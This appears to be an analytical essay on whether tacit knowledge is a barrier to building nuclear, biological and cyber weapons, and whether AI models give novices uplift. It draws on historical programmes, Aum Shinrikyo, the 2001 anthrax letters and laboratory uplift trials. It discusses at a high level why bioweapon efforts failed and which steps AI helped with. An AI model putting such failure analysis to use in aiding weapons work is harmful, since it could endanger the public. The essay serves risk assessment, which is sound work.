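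The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, reports the experiment's conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. In a 2003 account, the Archive says the physicists learned that their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb "if constructed and tested".

Nobody built or tested the design. The physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material, make the parts or find out why a part had failed. These jobs were why the staff at Los Alamos had grown so large. The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the design was a weak barrier, at least to trained physicists, but it provides little evidence about how hard a bomb is to manufacture.

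The physicists also depended on other people to tell them whether they had succeeded. According to the Nuclear Museum, two of them, Selden and Dobson, judged their success partly by how audiences reacted when they presented the work. Civilian officials were stunned, while weapons scientists were not surprised. The official report includes a critique of the design by two other experts, but censors removed so much of it that outsiders cannot tell how serious the objections were. A group working alone would have had no weapons laboratory to assess its design.

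The skill needed to build a crude nuclear weapon is still in dispute. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that someone who already had the nuclear material could make one with ordinary tools. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, arguing that the work would need specialists from several fields and that written descriptions would not replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no case of anyone trying, and they do not rule out Taylor's first view.

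### Biological weapons programmes

The fullest comparison of biological weapons programmes is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), in which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expanded her 2012 article. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, and compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and the programme run by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

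Well-funded state programmes achieved less than their sponsors hoped. By her figures, the Soviet programme lasted about sixty years and cost about $35 billion, while the American one lasted 27 years and cost about $700 million. Both produced weapons, but neither satisfied its own military. Iraq's programme ran for twenty years and South Africa's for twelve, and neither produced a weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

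Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle was usually a lack of practical knowledge, rather than a lack of materials. Living organisms change and respond to how people handle them, so staff had to learn by trial and error, and what they learned about one organism did not always apply to another. No single team member had all of this knowledge. When the American and Soviet programmes moved work between sites or teams, they had long delays and repeated failures.

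In a set of reviews of the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) pick out two of her other examples. One influenza experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and the published article was eight pages long. In the early 2000s the American government struggled to remake a foam for Trident missile warheads because the people who knew how had retired. Neither example shows how long a newcomer would need, because someone repeating an experiment can skip the original team's dead ends, and a new site may have different equipment as well as different people.

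Her own account gives other reasons for failure in every programme. The American programme had capable scientists, but it was repeatedly reorganised, poorly coordinated and a low political priority. It had nobody like General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and maintained its political support and funding. A government that gives a weapon low priority may fail to get one however much its scientists know.

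In the Soviet Union, political officials interfered in the science, facilities were far apart, and secrecy tightened after the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. Some staff falsified their results. This is a failure of checking, but fear and political pressure can cause it even when staff know an experiment has not worked. Eden cites a similar pattern from Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, where frightened scientists gave their leaders unrealistic reports of progress.

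Iraq's regime replaced experienced scientists in its biological programme with party loyalists, so bad management caused the programme's lack of skill. South Africa's scientists had much more freedom, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, their programme's director used that freedom for personal gain.

The effects of secrecy are also hard to separate from those of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in a 2012 article that organisational problems did more damage in covert programmes, because hiding a programme restricts the spread of knowledge.

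The reviewers admired the book but disputed some of its conclusions. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, complained that it never clearly defines success. He pointed to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the 1980s. Hymans inferred that a weapon for killing indiscriminately may be easier to make than one an army would accept.

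Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defines an effective weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that an accident with an unfinished product does not qualify. By that definition the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. This clarifies the definition but does not resolve Hymans's worry, because an attacker who does not care about reliability has less to get right than an army does.

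The definition also affects whether South Africa's programme counts as a failure. Hymans notes that the programme was mainly meant to supply poisons for assassinations, and that it did so. It failed by her standard, but its sponsors may have got what they wanted.

Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she says. He suggested that its size and disorder may have protected its scientists from Moscow's interference, while scientists in Iraq's small programme had no such protection. She answered that some directors and politicians worked around the system, and that scientists left alone do not always do good work, as South Africa shows. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought the Soviet programme had so many faults that it was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could help make new weapons. For the same reason, it is a poor basis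 for predicting what a well-run programme could do with modern tools.

Montgomery wanted a table comparing the cases factor by factor, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought the factors interacted too closely for that. Philip Egert, in Eden and colleagues, counts three internal and five external factors in the book, so there are eight possible explanations for five programmes. The cases are good evidence that money, materials and documents are not enough, but they cannot show how much of the remaining difficulty was due to tacit knowledge.

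### State hacking before AI agents

Software should avoid some of these problems, because a copied program is identical to the original and its user can run it immediately. Stuxnet, the best-studied state cyberattack from before AI agents, shows the limits of that advantage. The computer worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

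Jon Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argued that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme showed hacking favouring strong states over weak attackers, the opposite of what many writers believed at the time. The attackers needed programmers, people who understood the machinery of one particular plant, and detailed intelligence about that plant, and they set Iran back only temporarily.

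A programmer could find out within minutes whether the code ran, but running it on a computer couldn't show whether it would damage a centrifuge. According to press reports, the attackers tested that on centrifuges like Iran's.

Much of the effort was also needed because the attackers wanted to damage particular machines in a guarded plant without the operators realising why. A criminal who wants to lock the files of any company with weak security needs far less effort.

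In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that the cost of an attack depends mostly on an organisation's skill in handling complex technology, and that attackers often do well because their goals are simpler and defenders manage their systems badly. Precise physical damage is expensive, and she estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. But she also estimates that each side valued its goal at roughly a hundred times what it spent. Such a cost would hardly deter a rich state, though it could rule out a poor attacker.

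In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Max Smeets asks why so many states have announced military cyber forces and so few can use them effectively. He lists five requirements: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He puts people first, counting testers, administrators and legal advisers as well as hackers. Here too, factors other than skill could explain the gap. Armed forces compete with private companies for staff, and a government may set up a cyber command for prestige without much intention of using it.

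Finished tools, however, can pass on skill in a way that bomb designs did not. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. About a month later the WannaCry worm, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used one of the leaked exploits to spread around the world. By contrast, the Soviet Union had needed four years to turn Fuchs's documents into a bomb. The parts that WannaCry's makers added themselves were weaker, and a flaw in that code let a security researcher halt most of the outbreak within a day.

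### Programmes missing from the record

Historians can study only the programmes they know about. Much of the evidence on biological weapons came out because the Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and South Africa changed its government. The comparison would omit a government that secretly built such a weapon and stayed in power, which would make building one look harder than it is.

South Africa's nuclear programme shows that a state can build a weapon and keep it hidden for years. It had a usable weapon by 1979, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, but the government did not admit this until 1993. They also name it as a possible exception to the rule that nuclear programmes were larger and more laborious than a crude bomb would require, so the clearest hidden success on record may have been one of the easier programmes.

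Failed programmes can also go unrecorded, because a government that gave up after two years may have left no trace. Outsiders sometimes believe in programmes that barely exist. Dennis recalls that the United States built its first atomic bomb believing it was racing Germany, which had already decided against a comparable effort. Hidden failures would make the task look easier than it is, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the hidden successes.

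The state hacking operations missing from the public record are probably mostly successful ones. Researchers could study Stuxnet because it spread beyond its target and security companies found it, but they can't study an operation that works and stays hidden.

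## Terrorist groups and individuals

Terrorist groups have fewer people and less money than states, so they more closely resemble the unskilled attacker in the argument about AI. But very few cases involve biological weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made one in the 1990s, and that effort apparently harmed nobody. The other was by whoever posted anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. Bombings are more common and show what people can learn from manuals, though making a bomb is different from making a biological weapon.

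### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election but won hardly any votes. Asahara then set out to hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting. The sect had money, its own buildings and several members with scientific or medical degrees.

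Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical weapons because those had killed people. Apparently nobody questioned senior members in detail about the biological work until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and wrote to former leaders, some on death row. According to the study's summary, reprinted in Wittes's *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the biological programme was a failure and the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

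Aum released what it hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near government and military sites, and later tried anthrax, but nobody seems to have fallen ill. Its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed people in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the total at 20 dead and thousands ill. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, treats even the subway attack as a sign of how hard such weapons are to make, because a rich group with scientific knowledge killed only 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space.

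Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes partly to tacit knowledge. Biology, he said, takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", but with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The sect failed at biological weapons and partly succeeded at chemical ones under the same leader and with the same need for secrecy, so this is a closer comparison than most of those between countries.

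The two programmes also differed in equipment and training. Chemical equipment was easy to buy. Aum's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a graduate degree in organic chemistry, while Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses but was trying to grow bacteria. The contrast between the programmes may therefore partly reflect how well each man's training suited his work.

Aum's biologists also may not count as unskilled. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls them novices in her book because they had a general education in biology but no practical expertise in the work, but most people would call a virologist an expert. Either way, they knew more biology than the untrained attacker in the argument about AI, and they still failed.

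### What the sect knew about its own results

If the argument about verification is right, an unskilled group should struggle to tell that its work is bad. But Aum had several signs that its botulinum product didn't work. According to Bleek, members tested it on mice, which showed no toxic effects. One member fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and did not become ill. The sect released it anyway, and members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed well. In 1993 the sect began producing anthrax in bulk, again without evidence that its material was dangerous.

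As with the TEA laser, noticing the failure was easier than explaining it, and analysts still disagree about the causes. Bleek describes the failure as "over determined", meaning that if the sect had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. Danzig and colleagues warn that even a retrospective study like theirs has gaps and uncertainties.

The way the sect was organised probably explains part of why it ignored its own tests. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with useful skills. Some of them exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The sect also isolated or killed dissidents, so members had good reason not to report bad news. Asahara concluded from the repeated failures that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

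The authorities did not correct him, because they did not recognise the attacks. When neighbours complained about the smell from one release, police took samples but tested them only after the subway attack.

### What a competent adviser would have caught

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) mentions a hypothesis that Aum failed partly because Endo had misunderstood a basic point of biology. The paper argues that this shows how a chatbot could help, though it accepts that Aum had other problems. If the hypothesis is right, Endo lacked explicit knowledge, and a current model would very likely notice the mistake if he described his plan.

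A competent adviser would also have taken the mouse test seriously. But the sect already had that result, so the advice would have mattered only if somebody in charge listened. A chatbot might have given Asahara more honest answers than his deputies did, because he could not have punished it for bad news. But the deputies would probably have questioned it themselves and reported its answers to him.

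Danzig's team also found that the sect may have knowingly acquired a harmless form of anthrax, which many analysts had thought was a mistake. Two senior members said that those working on it knew it was harmless and planned to make it dangerous. Bleek thinks they almost certainly couldn't have done so. If the members' account is true, the sect needed the skill to carry out its plan rather than someone to point out an error.

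In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that each step may have looked correct on paper and that Aum's experts lacked experience with the particular work. She adds that a novice's experiments can fail for weeks without the novice knowing why. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that she exaggerates, because most of the handling she describes needs only basic coordination and first-year chemistry. The reader blamed Aum's failure on "freakish incompetence" that other groups might not repeat. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task.

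Aum's failure had several causes, so correcting one mistake would probably not have given it a biological weapon. But a chatbot could help with one problem after another, provided that the user notices each failure and can describe it well enough. Danzig's team had interviews with the people involved and still could not be sure what had gone wrong. A chatbot working from the members' descriptions would have faced much of the same uncertainty, although it could have suggested further tests while the work was still going on.

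Police pressure also held Aum back, a problem that better advice on biology would not have solved. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, members expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, badly disrupted the work.

Poor planning also limited the harm from the sarin attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of a non-profit research group, as saying that the sect hadn't worked out where or how to release the sarin. The article suggests that today's AI might have helped with this, because it is already good at some kinds of logistics. Most tests of AI and biological weapons cover laboratory work, so they wouldn't measure this sort of help.

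Danzig's team also warns against being reassured by failures, because Aum had many before and alongside its successes. The sect kept returning to these weapons for about five years, despite accidents and interruptions. At least for chemical weapons, its difficulties look more like the delays seen in state programmes than a permanent limit. Police ended its attempt to make biological weapons, so nobody can say whether it would eventually have succeeded.

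### Manuals without practice

The political scientist Michael Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain studying how militants learn. He interviewed many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officers. His article *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) uses the Greek words techne for explicit technical knowledge and métis for practical know-how, which varies from place to place. In *Beyond the Internet* (2010), he draws on this distinction to dispute the idea that online material can replace training camps and experience.

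Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. Kenney says they lacked the bomb-making skill of the "petty criminals" who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier. Two of the earlier attackers had trained in Pakistan. The comparison shows that general education does not replace relevant practice, though two plots can differ in many other ways.

A lot of the métis, or practical knowledge, in Kenney's cases had nothing to do with weapons. Two experienced fighters who were originally meant to be pilots in the September 11 attacks struggled to rent a flat in California, learn English and train to fly. Al-Qaeda replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years. Several of the Madrid bombers of 2004 knew the city well and had contacts from drug dealing. A chatbot could now help a newcomer with English or a rental form, but it would help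 much less with finding criminals to trust.

Militants who want practical skill also have to practise, which exposes them to the police. Some trainers let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day of a course. This protects the group but leaves the students with almost no practice. Hackers can often practise privately at home, so this barrier should be much weaker for hacking.

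Kenney's work also gives a reason to doubt that errors matter to the result, the second premise of the argument about AI. In the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), he describes the Madrid and London attacks as full of basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness", yet they killed many people. An attack on a crowded train seems to leave much more room for error than Aum's biological work, which left very little.

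### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites investigators' conclusion that the sender had specialist knowledge and access to highly sophisticated equipment. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

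Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts the 2001 anthrax letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent them, the attacker was an expert with decades of practice, which fits the idea that skill is the main barrier. But Ivins also had dangerous material, a laboratory and a job that explained why he was there. The case can't show whether someone with his access but without his skill would have failed.

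### Breivik and the RAND paper

Brent and McKelvey think it is a mistake to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Roger Brent is a biologist and Greg McKelvey a researcher at RAND, the American research organisation that published their paper. The abstract of an early version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, June 2025), states that safety assessments "mistakenly assume" that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. The December version's warning about a false sense of security is easier to defend, because a barrier can exist and still be too weak to rely on.

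Brent and McKelvey's main human example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist. On 22 July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 more in an attack on a youth camp, mostly by shooting. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, summarises their account of him. He had no formal scientific training and learned largely from the internet, but he carried out difficult chemical work alone, from the first idea to a working bomb. Besides following instructions, he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that the work he described was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

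They define knowledge as no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. They divide technical work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that AI can describe these in words. To test this, they asked three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and found the guidance accurate.

This is good evidence that models in 2024 could already give experts correct answers. It is weaker evidence about novices, who may not know what to ask. They may also not know which answer to trust, as was the case for many participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

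Breivik's case is also weak evidence about uplift, because he had no AI. It may show that a determined novice can sometimes succeed with written sources from the internet alone. An earlier report, RAND (2024), found that model output about planning a biological attack mostly matched information already on the internet, and concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk. Anyone who argues from Breivik's case that determined novices can succeed with written sources therefore still has to show what AI would add. One possible answer is that few people have his persistence, and AI could help people who would otherwise give up do the same work.

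Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gives another reason to think AI might supply knowledge that experts call tacit. His team designed the Virology Capabilities Test and was shocked by how well a model did on it. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they, unlike a model, cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. In Collins's terms, some of this would be relational knowledge that people had mistaken for a deeper kind. Attackers would still need somatic skill, though in an Anthropic pilot described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), all eight participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks.

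### Whether Breivik's case applies to biology

Breivik may still have needed tacit knowledge, since he had to troubleshoot repeatedly and people acquire much of their tacit knowledge that way. But he seems to have succeeded without a teacher, whereas Collins's laser builders all needed contact with someone who had a working laser, and many writers on biological weapons stress apprenticeship. So a novice working in secret can sometimes acquire enough skill alone, given time and the chance to practise.

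The claim about complexity is less convincing. As the ten-step model showed, a long job can still be manageable for a novice if each step gives a clear sign of whether it worked. To compare Breivik's work with virology, one would need to know how often each gives a clear result and how long that takes, which can't be learned by counting or ranking the operations.

Aum partly succeeded at chemistry but failed at biology, which is a direct reason for caution about drawing conclusions about one from the other. Breivik's case shows that someone without formal training can do the kind of chemistry he did, but it doesn't show how he would have done in biology. His manifesto advocated using anthrax, but Bleek reports no evidence that he ever obtained it or the ability to make it. He may never have seriously tried, so we can't count this as a failed attempt.

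Using Breivik as the example is also a problem because he succeeded. People who tried similar work and gave up rarely leave a detailed account, and the doctors who tried to build bombs in 2007 failed. His success shows that a person without formal training can do the task, but not how many such people would manage it. The account of his work also comes largely from Breivik himself, who was writing partly to instruct and impress his followers.

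The argument therefore needs an example from biology, or a trial in which novices do the work, but none of this shows that biology is safe from a person like him.

### The dispute over de-skilling

The disagreement is older than chatbots. Some founders of synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, predicted that their field would let almost anyone do such work. Critics call this idea "de-skilling". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, quotes one of the founders, Rob Carlson, calling the "proliferation of skills" inevitable.

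The prediction helped promote the field, but it also alarmed security officials. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how this put synthetic biologists in an awkward position, because the more their field succeeded in removing the need for tacit knowledge, the more useful it would be to outsiders and the more dangerous it would become.

*Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* summarises the objections that the work still takes advanced skills, long laboratory training and a lot of infrastructure, even with more standard parts and machines, and that an attacker who succeeded in the laboratory would then have to scale it up.

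Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published by the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She argues that analysts who say AI can put the missing knowledge into words define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips. In her view, it also includes personal skills that people may not know they are using, and that they pass on by working side by side for long periods.

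She also objects to judging a technology by its effect on one stage. Turning an organism into a weapon takes several more stages, each of which needs different skills and can spoil the earlier work. A Soviet plant took five years to produce a weapon designed elsewhere, even though it had full written instructions, samples and help from the weapon's designers. So an AI that made the first stage easy might leave the whole project almost as hard as before.

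This is a stronger reply to the virology test than to Breivik's case. Brent and McKelvey tested advice on one laboratory task, which is far from a finished weapon. Breivik, however, carried out every stage of a project alone. His case shows that integration does not always require a team, although his work did not involve living organisms.

The 2001 anthrax letters also raise a problem for her argument that no single person can possess all the kinds of tacit knowledge involved. If the FBI was right, one person made the anthrax and delivered it. The case doesn't refute her account of large programmes, because he had spent his career in an institution with a lot of shared experience and chose a very simple delivery method. But her examples come mostly from states that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, and someone who settles for much less has fewer stages to connect.

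Neither side has shown how AI affects integration. A single model can answer questions about every discipline involved, which might give a lone attacker some of the breadth of a team. However, its advice would not draw on experience with the attacker's equipment, and it could account for local problems only if the attacker noticed and reported them. Brent and McKelvey also accept that some barriers are physical. In a passage quoted in Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, they and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, concede that some people cannot get access to the right laboratories, but add that such barriers "are falling apart".

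Olvera expects the skill barrier to weaken too, but for a different reason. She thinks automated laboratories could eventually take over much of the delicate handling that people now learn by practice. Such systems are not much use to a novice at present, because experts have to adjust them for each new kind of work. If she is right, how much the barrier weakens will depend more on progress in laboratory automation than on AI's ability to explain the work.

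### How much the rarity of attacks shows

Biological attacks are rare, and the alarm about them after Aum turned out to be exaggerated. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior public figures and political scientists expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. The rarity of biological attacks may have more to do with what attackers want than with how hard the weapons are to make, though people often take it as evidence that they are very hard to make. Olvera points out that biological weapons are hard to aim or time, and that an attacker will usually find a gun or a bomb cheaper and more predictable. Breivik had written in favour of anthrax, but he used a gun and a bomb.

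Many people with the relevant training also have no wish to hurt anyone. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, and almost none of these graduates have attacked anybody with a biological weapon. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge stops people.

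Experts disagree about how many people already have the ability, and so about the size of the barrier that AI might lower. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse a virus's genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps two or three times as many with the private sector included. The other estimated 40 to 70, so their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night.

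The higher estimate would mean that thousands of people could already try and that almost all of them choose not to. This is less reassuring about AI than about biologists, because AI could make many more people capable. Suppose one capable person in 100,000 would attack in a given decade. With 10,000 capable people, there would be one attack a century on average. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million, there would be one a year. These figures are invented, and newly capable people might be more or less violent than biologists, or might prefer guns. But they illustrate how skill could be an important barrier even if most people who have it are harmless.

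## Trials with novices in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task, let a randomly chosen group use AI, and compare the results. With enough participants, random selection should make the two groups alike in everything else, such as intelligence and patience. The history of weapons programmes provides no comparison as well controlled as this.

Choosing a suitable task is difficult. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. If most people can finish it anyway, AI has little room to help. But if hardly anyone finishes even with AI, the trial compares only a handful of successes. The Los Alamos task turned out to be too easy, and those in the largest trial so far too hard.

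Each trial also tested particular models with particular people for a limited number of hours. In an article for METR, a co-author of the largest trial points out that the result depends on both the model's ability and how well participants use it, so slow learners can make a strong model look weak. Students paid by the hour may also give up sooner than a determined attacker. The models tested become outdated quickly, and four new leading models came out while that trial was running.

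### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

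The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At the start, these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not the method. Participants had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

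The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team had also registered in advance that its main measure of success would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so it could not choose a more favorable measure later.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
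| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, with the biggest difference in cell culture (growing cells). That difference had a P value of 0.059, which means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. This is just above the usual 5% threshold. The test counted only gaps in AI's favour, and counting gaps in either direction would roughly double the P value.

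The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that passes the threshold. Leaving out people who quit can bias the comparison, because having AI might affect who quits, but the same number stayed in each group.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success, but they estimated about an 85% chance that it helped.

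The team then split the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with AI than without it had completed every step except the final one of assembling the DNA. Anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results in favor of AI are far from independent and are weaker evidence than their number implies. Still, they suggest that AI helped people to start the tasks and get further through them.

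### What the small number of successes can show

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

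A very large benefit is roughly what people had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest with 8% and 16%.

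The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and they greatly overestimated how well novices would do, even without AI. This counts against the idea that specialists exaggerate how much hidden skill their work takes, since that would have led them to underestimate novices. But there were too few virologists for this to be strong evidence, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

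Participants who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus had been independent, about four of the 153 participants would have done both, given the rates in the table. At least nine did, because nine finished the whole sequence. Some of this clustering comes from people who quit early and so failed at everything. But some novices were probably much better at the work than others, so the students' average results may not predict how well an unusually able or persistent attacker would do.

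### What participants failed to notice

The trial also produced evidence on the need to check AI output. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the AI, but assembling DNA was harder because they had to choose the right pieces from a collection and the right materials to join them. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to make a correct one.

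In this task, participants could check their work automatically by submitting samples for sequencing, which showed within a day whether their DNA matched the target. More than four in five still never completed the task. Some never produced a sample to submit. The rest could learn from a failed check that something had gone wrong, but not necessarily what, as with the TEA laser.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that changes the interpretation of the trial. They re-examined the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 had requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so poor hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

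But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. These figures cover only people with AI, so they don't show how often people choose wrongly without it.

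Choosing the pieces took only computer work, and Rodriguez and colleagues had expected the models to get it right if users gave them enough context. So for nearly half of the people who got as far as requesting materials, something had already gone wrong before manual skill could matter. This is good evidence for part of the argument about verification, because the models made errors that mattered and many novices did not catch them. But it also suggests the barrier may not last, because a better model can remove this kind of error without the user learning anything.

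If all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful than the others, in which case they were probably better in the laboratory too.

Participants who had AI noticed its shortcomings. Between the second week and the eighth, they came to think it had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work itself probably didn't cause this difference. But people can know that an AI is unreliable without knowing which of its answers to reject.

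People who used the AI more did not do clearly better at cell culture. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavy use, and people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Two in five people with AI never uploaded a photograph, but uploading more photographs did not predict success either.

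### A skill that novices learned

The cell culture result is the best evidence in the trial against the tacit knowledge barrier. The task requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Video may have replaced some of a mentor's demonstrations, which would fit both groups' preference for YouTube.

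This lends some support to Brent and McKelvey, who think tacit knowledge is a weak barrier, though the internet group succeeded through practice and video, not AI. It also fits the idea that the need for somatic skill causes a delay rather than a permanent limit.

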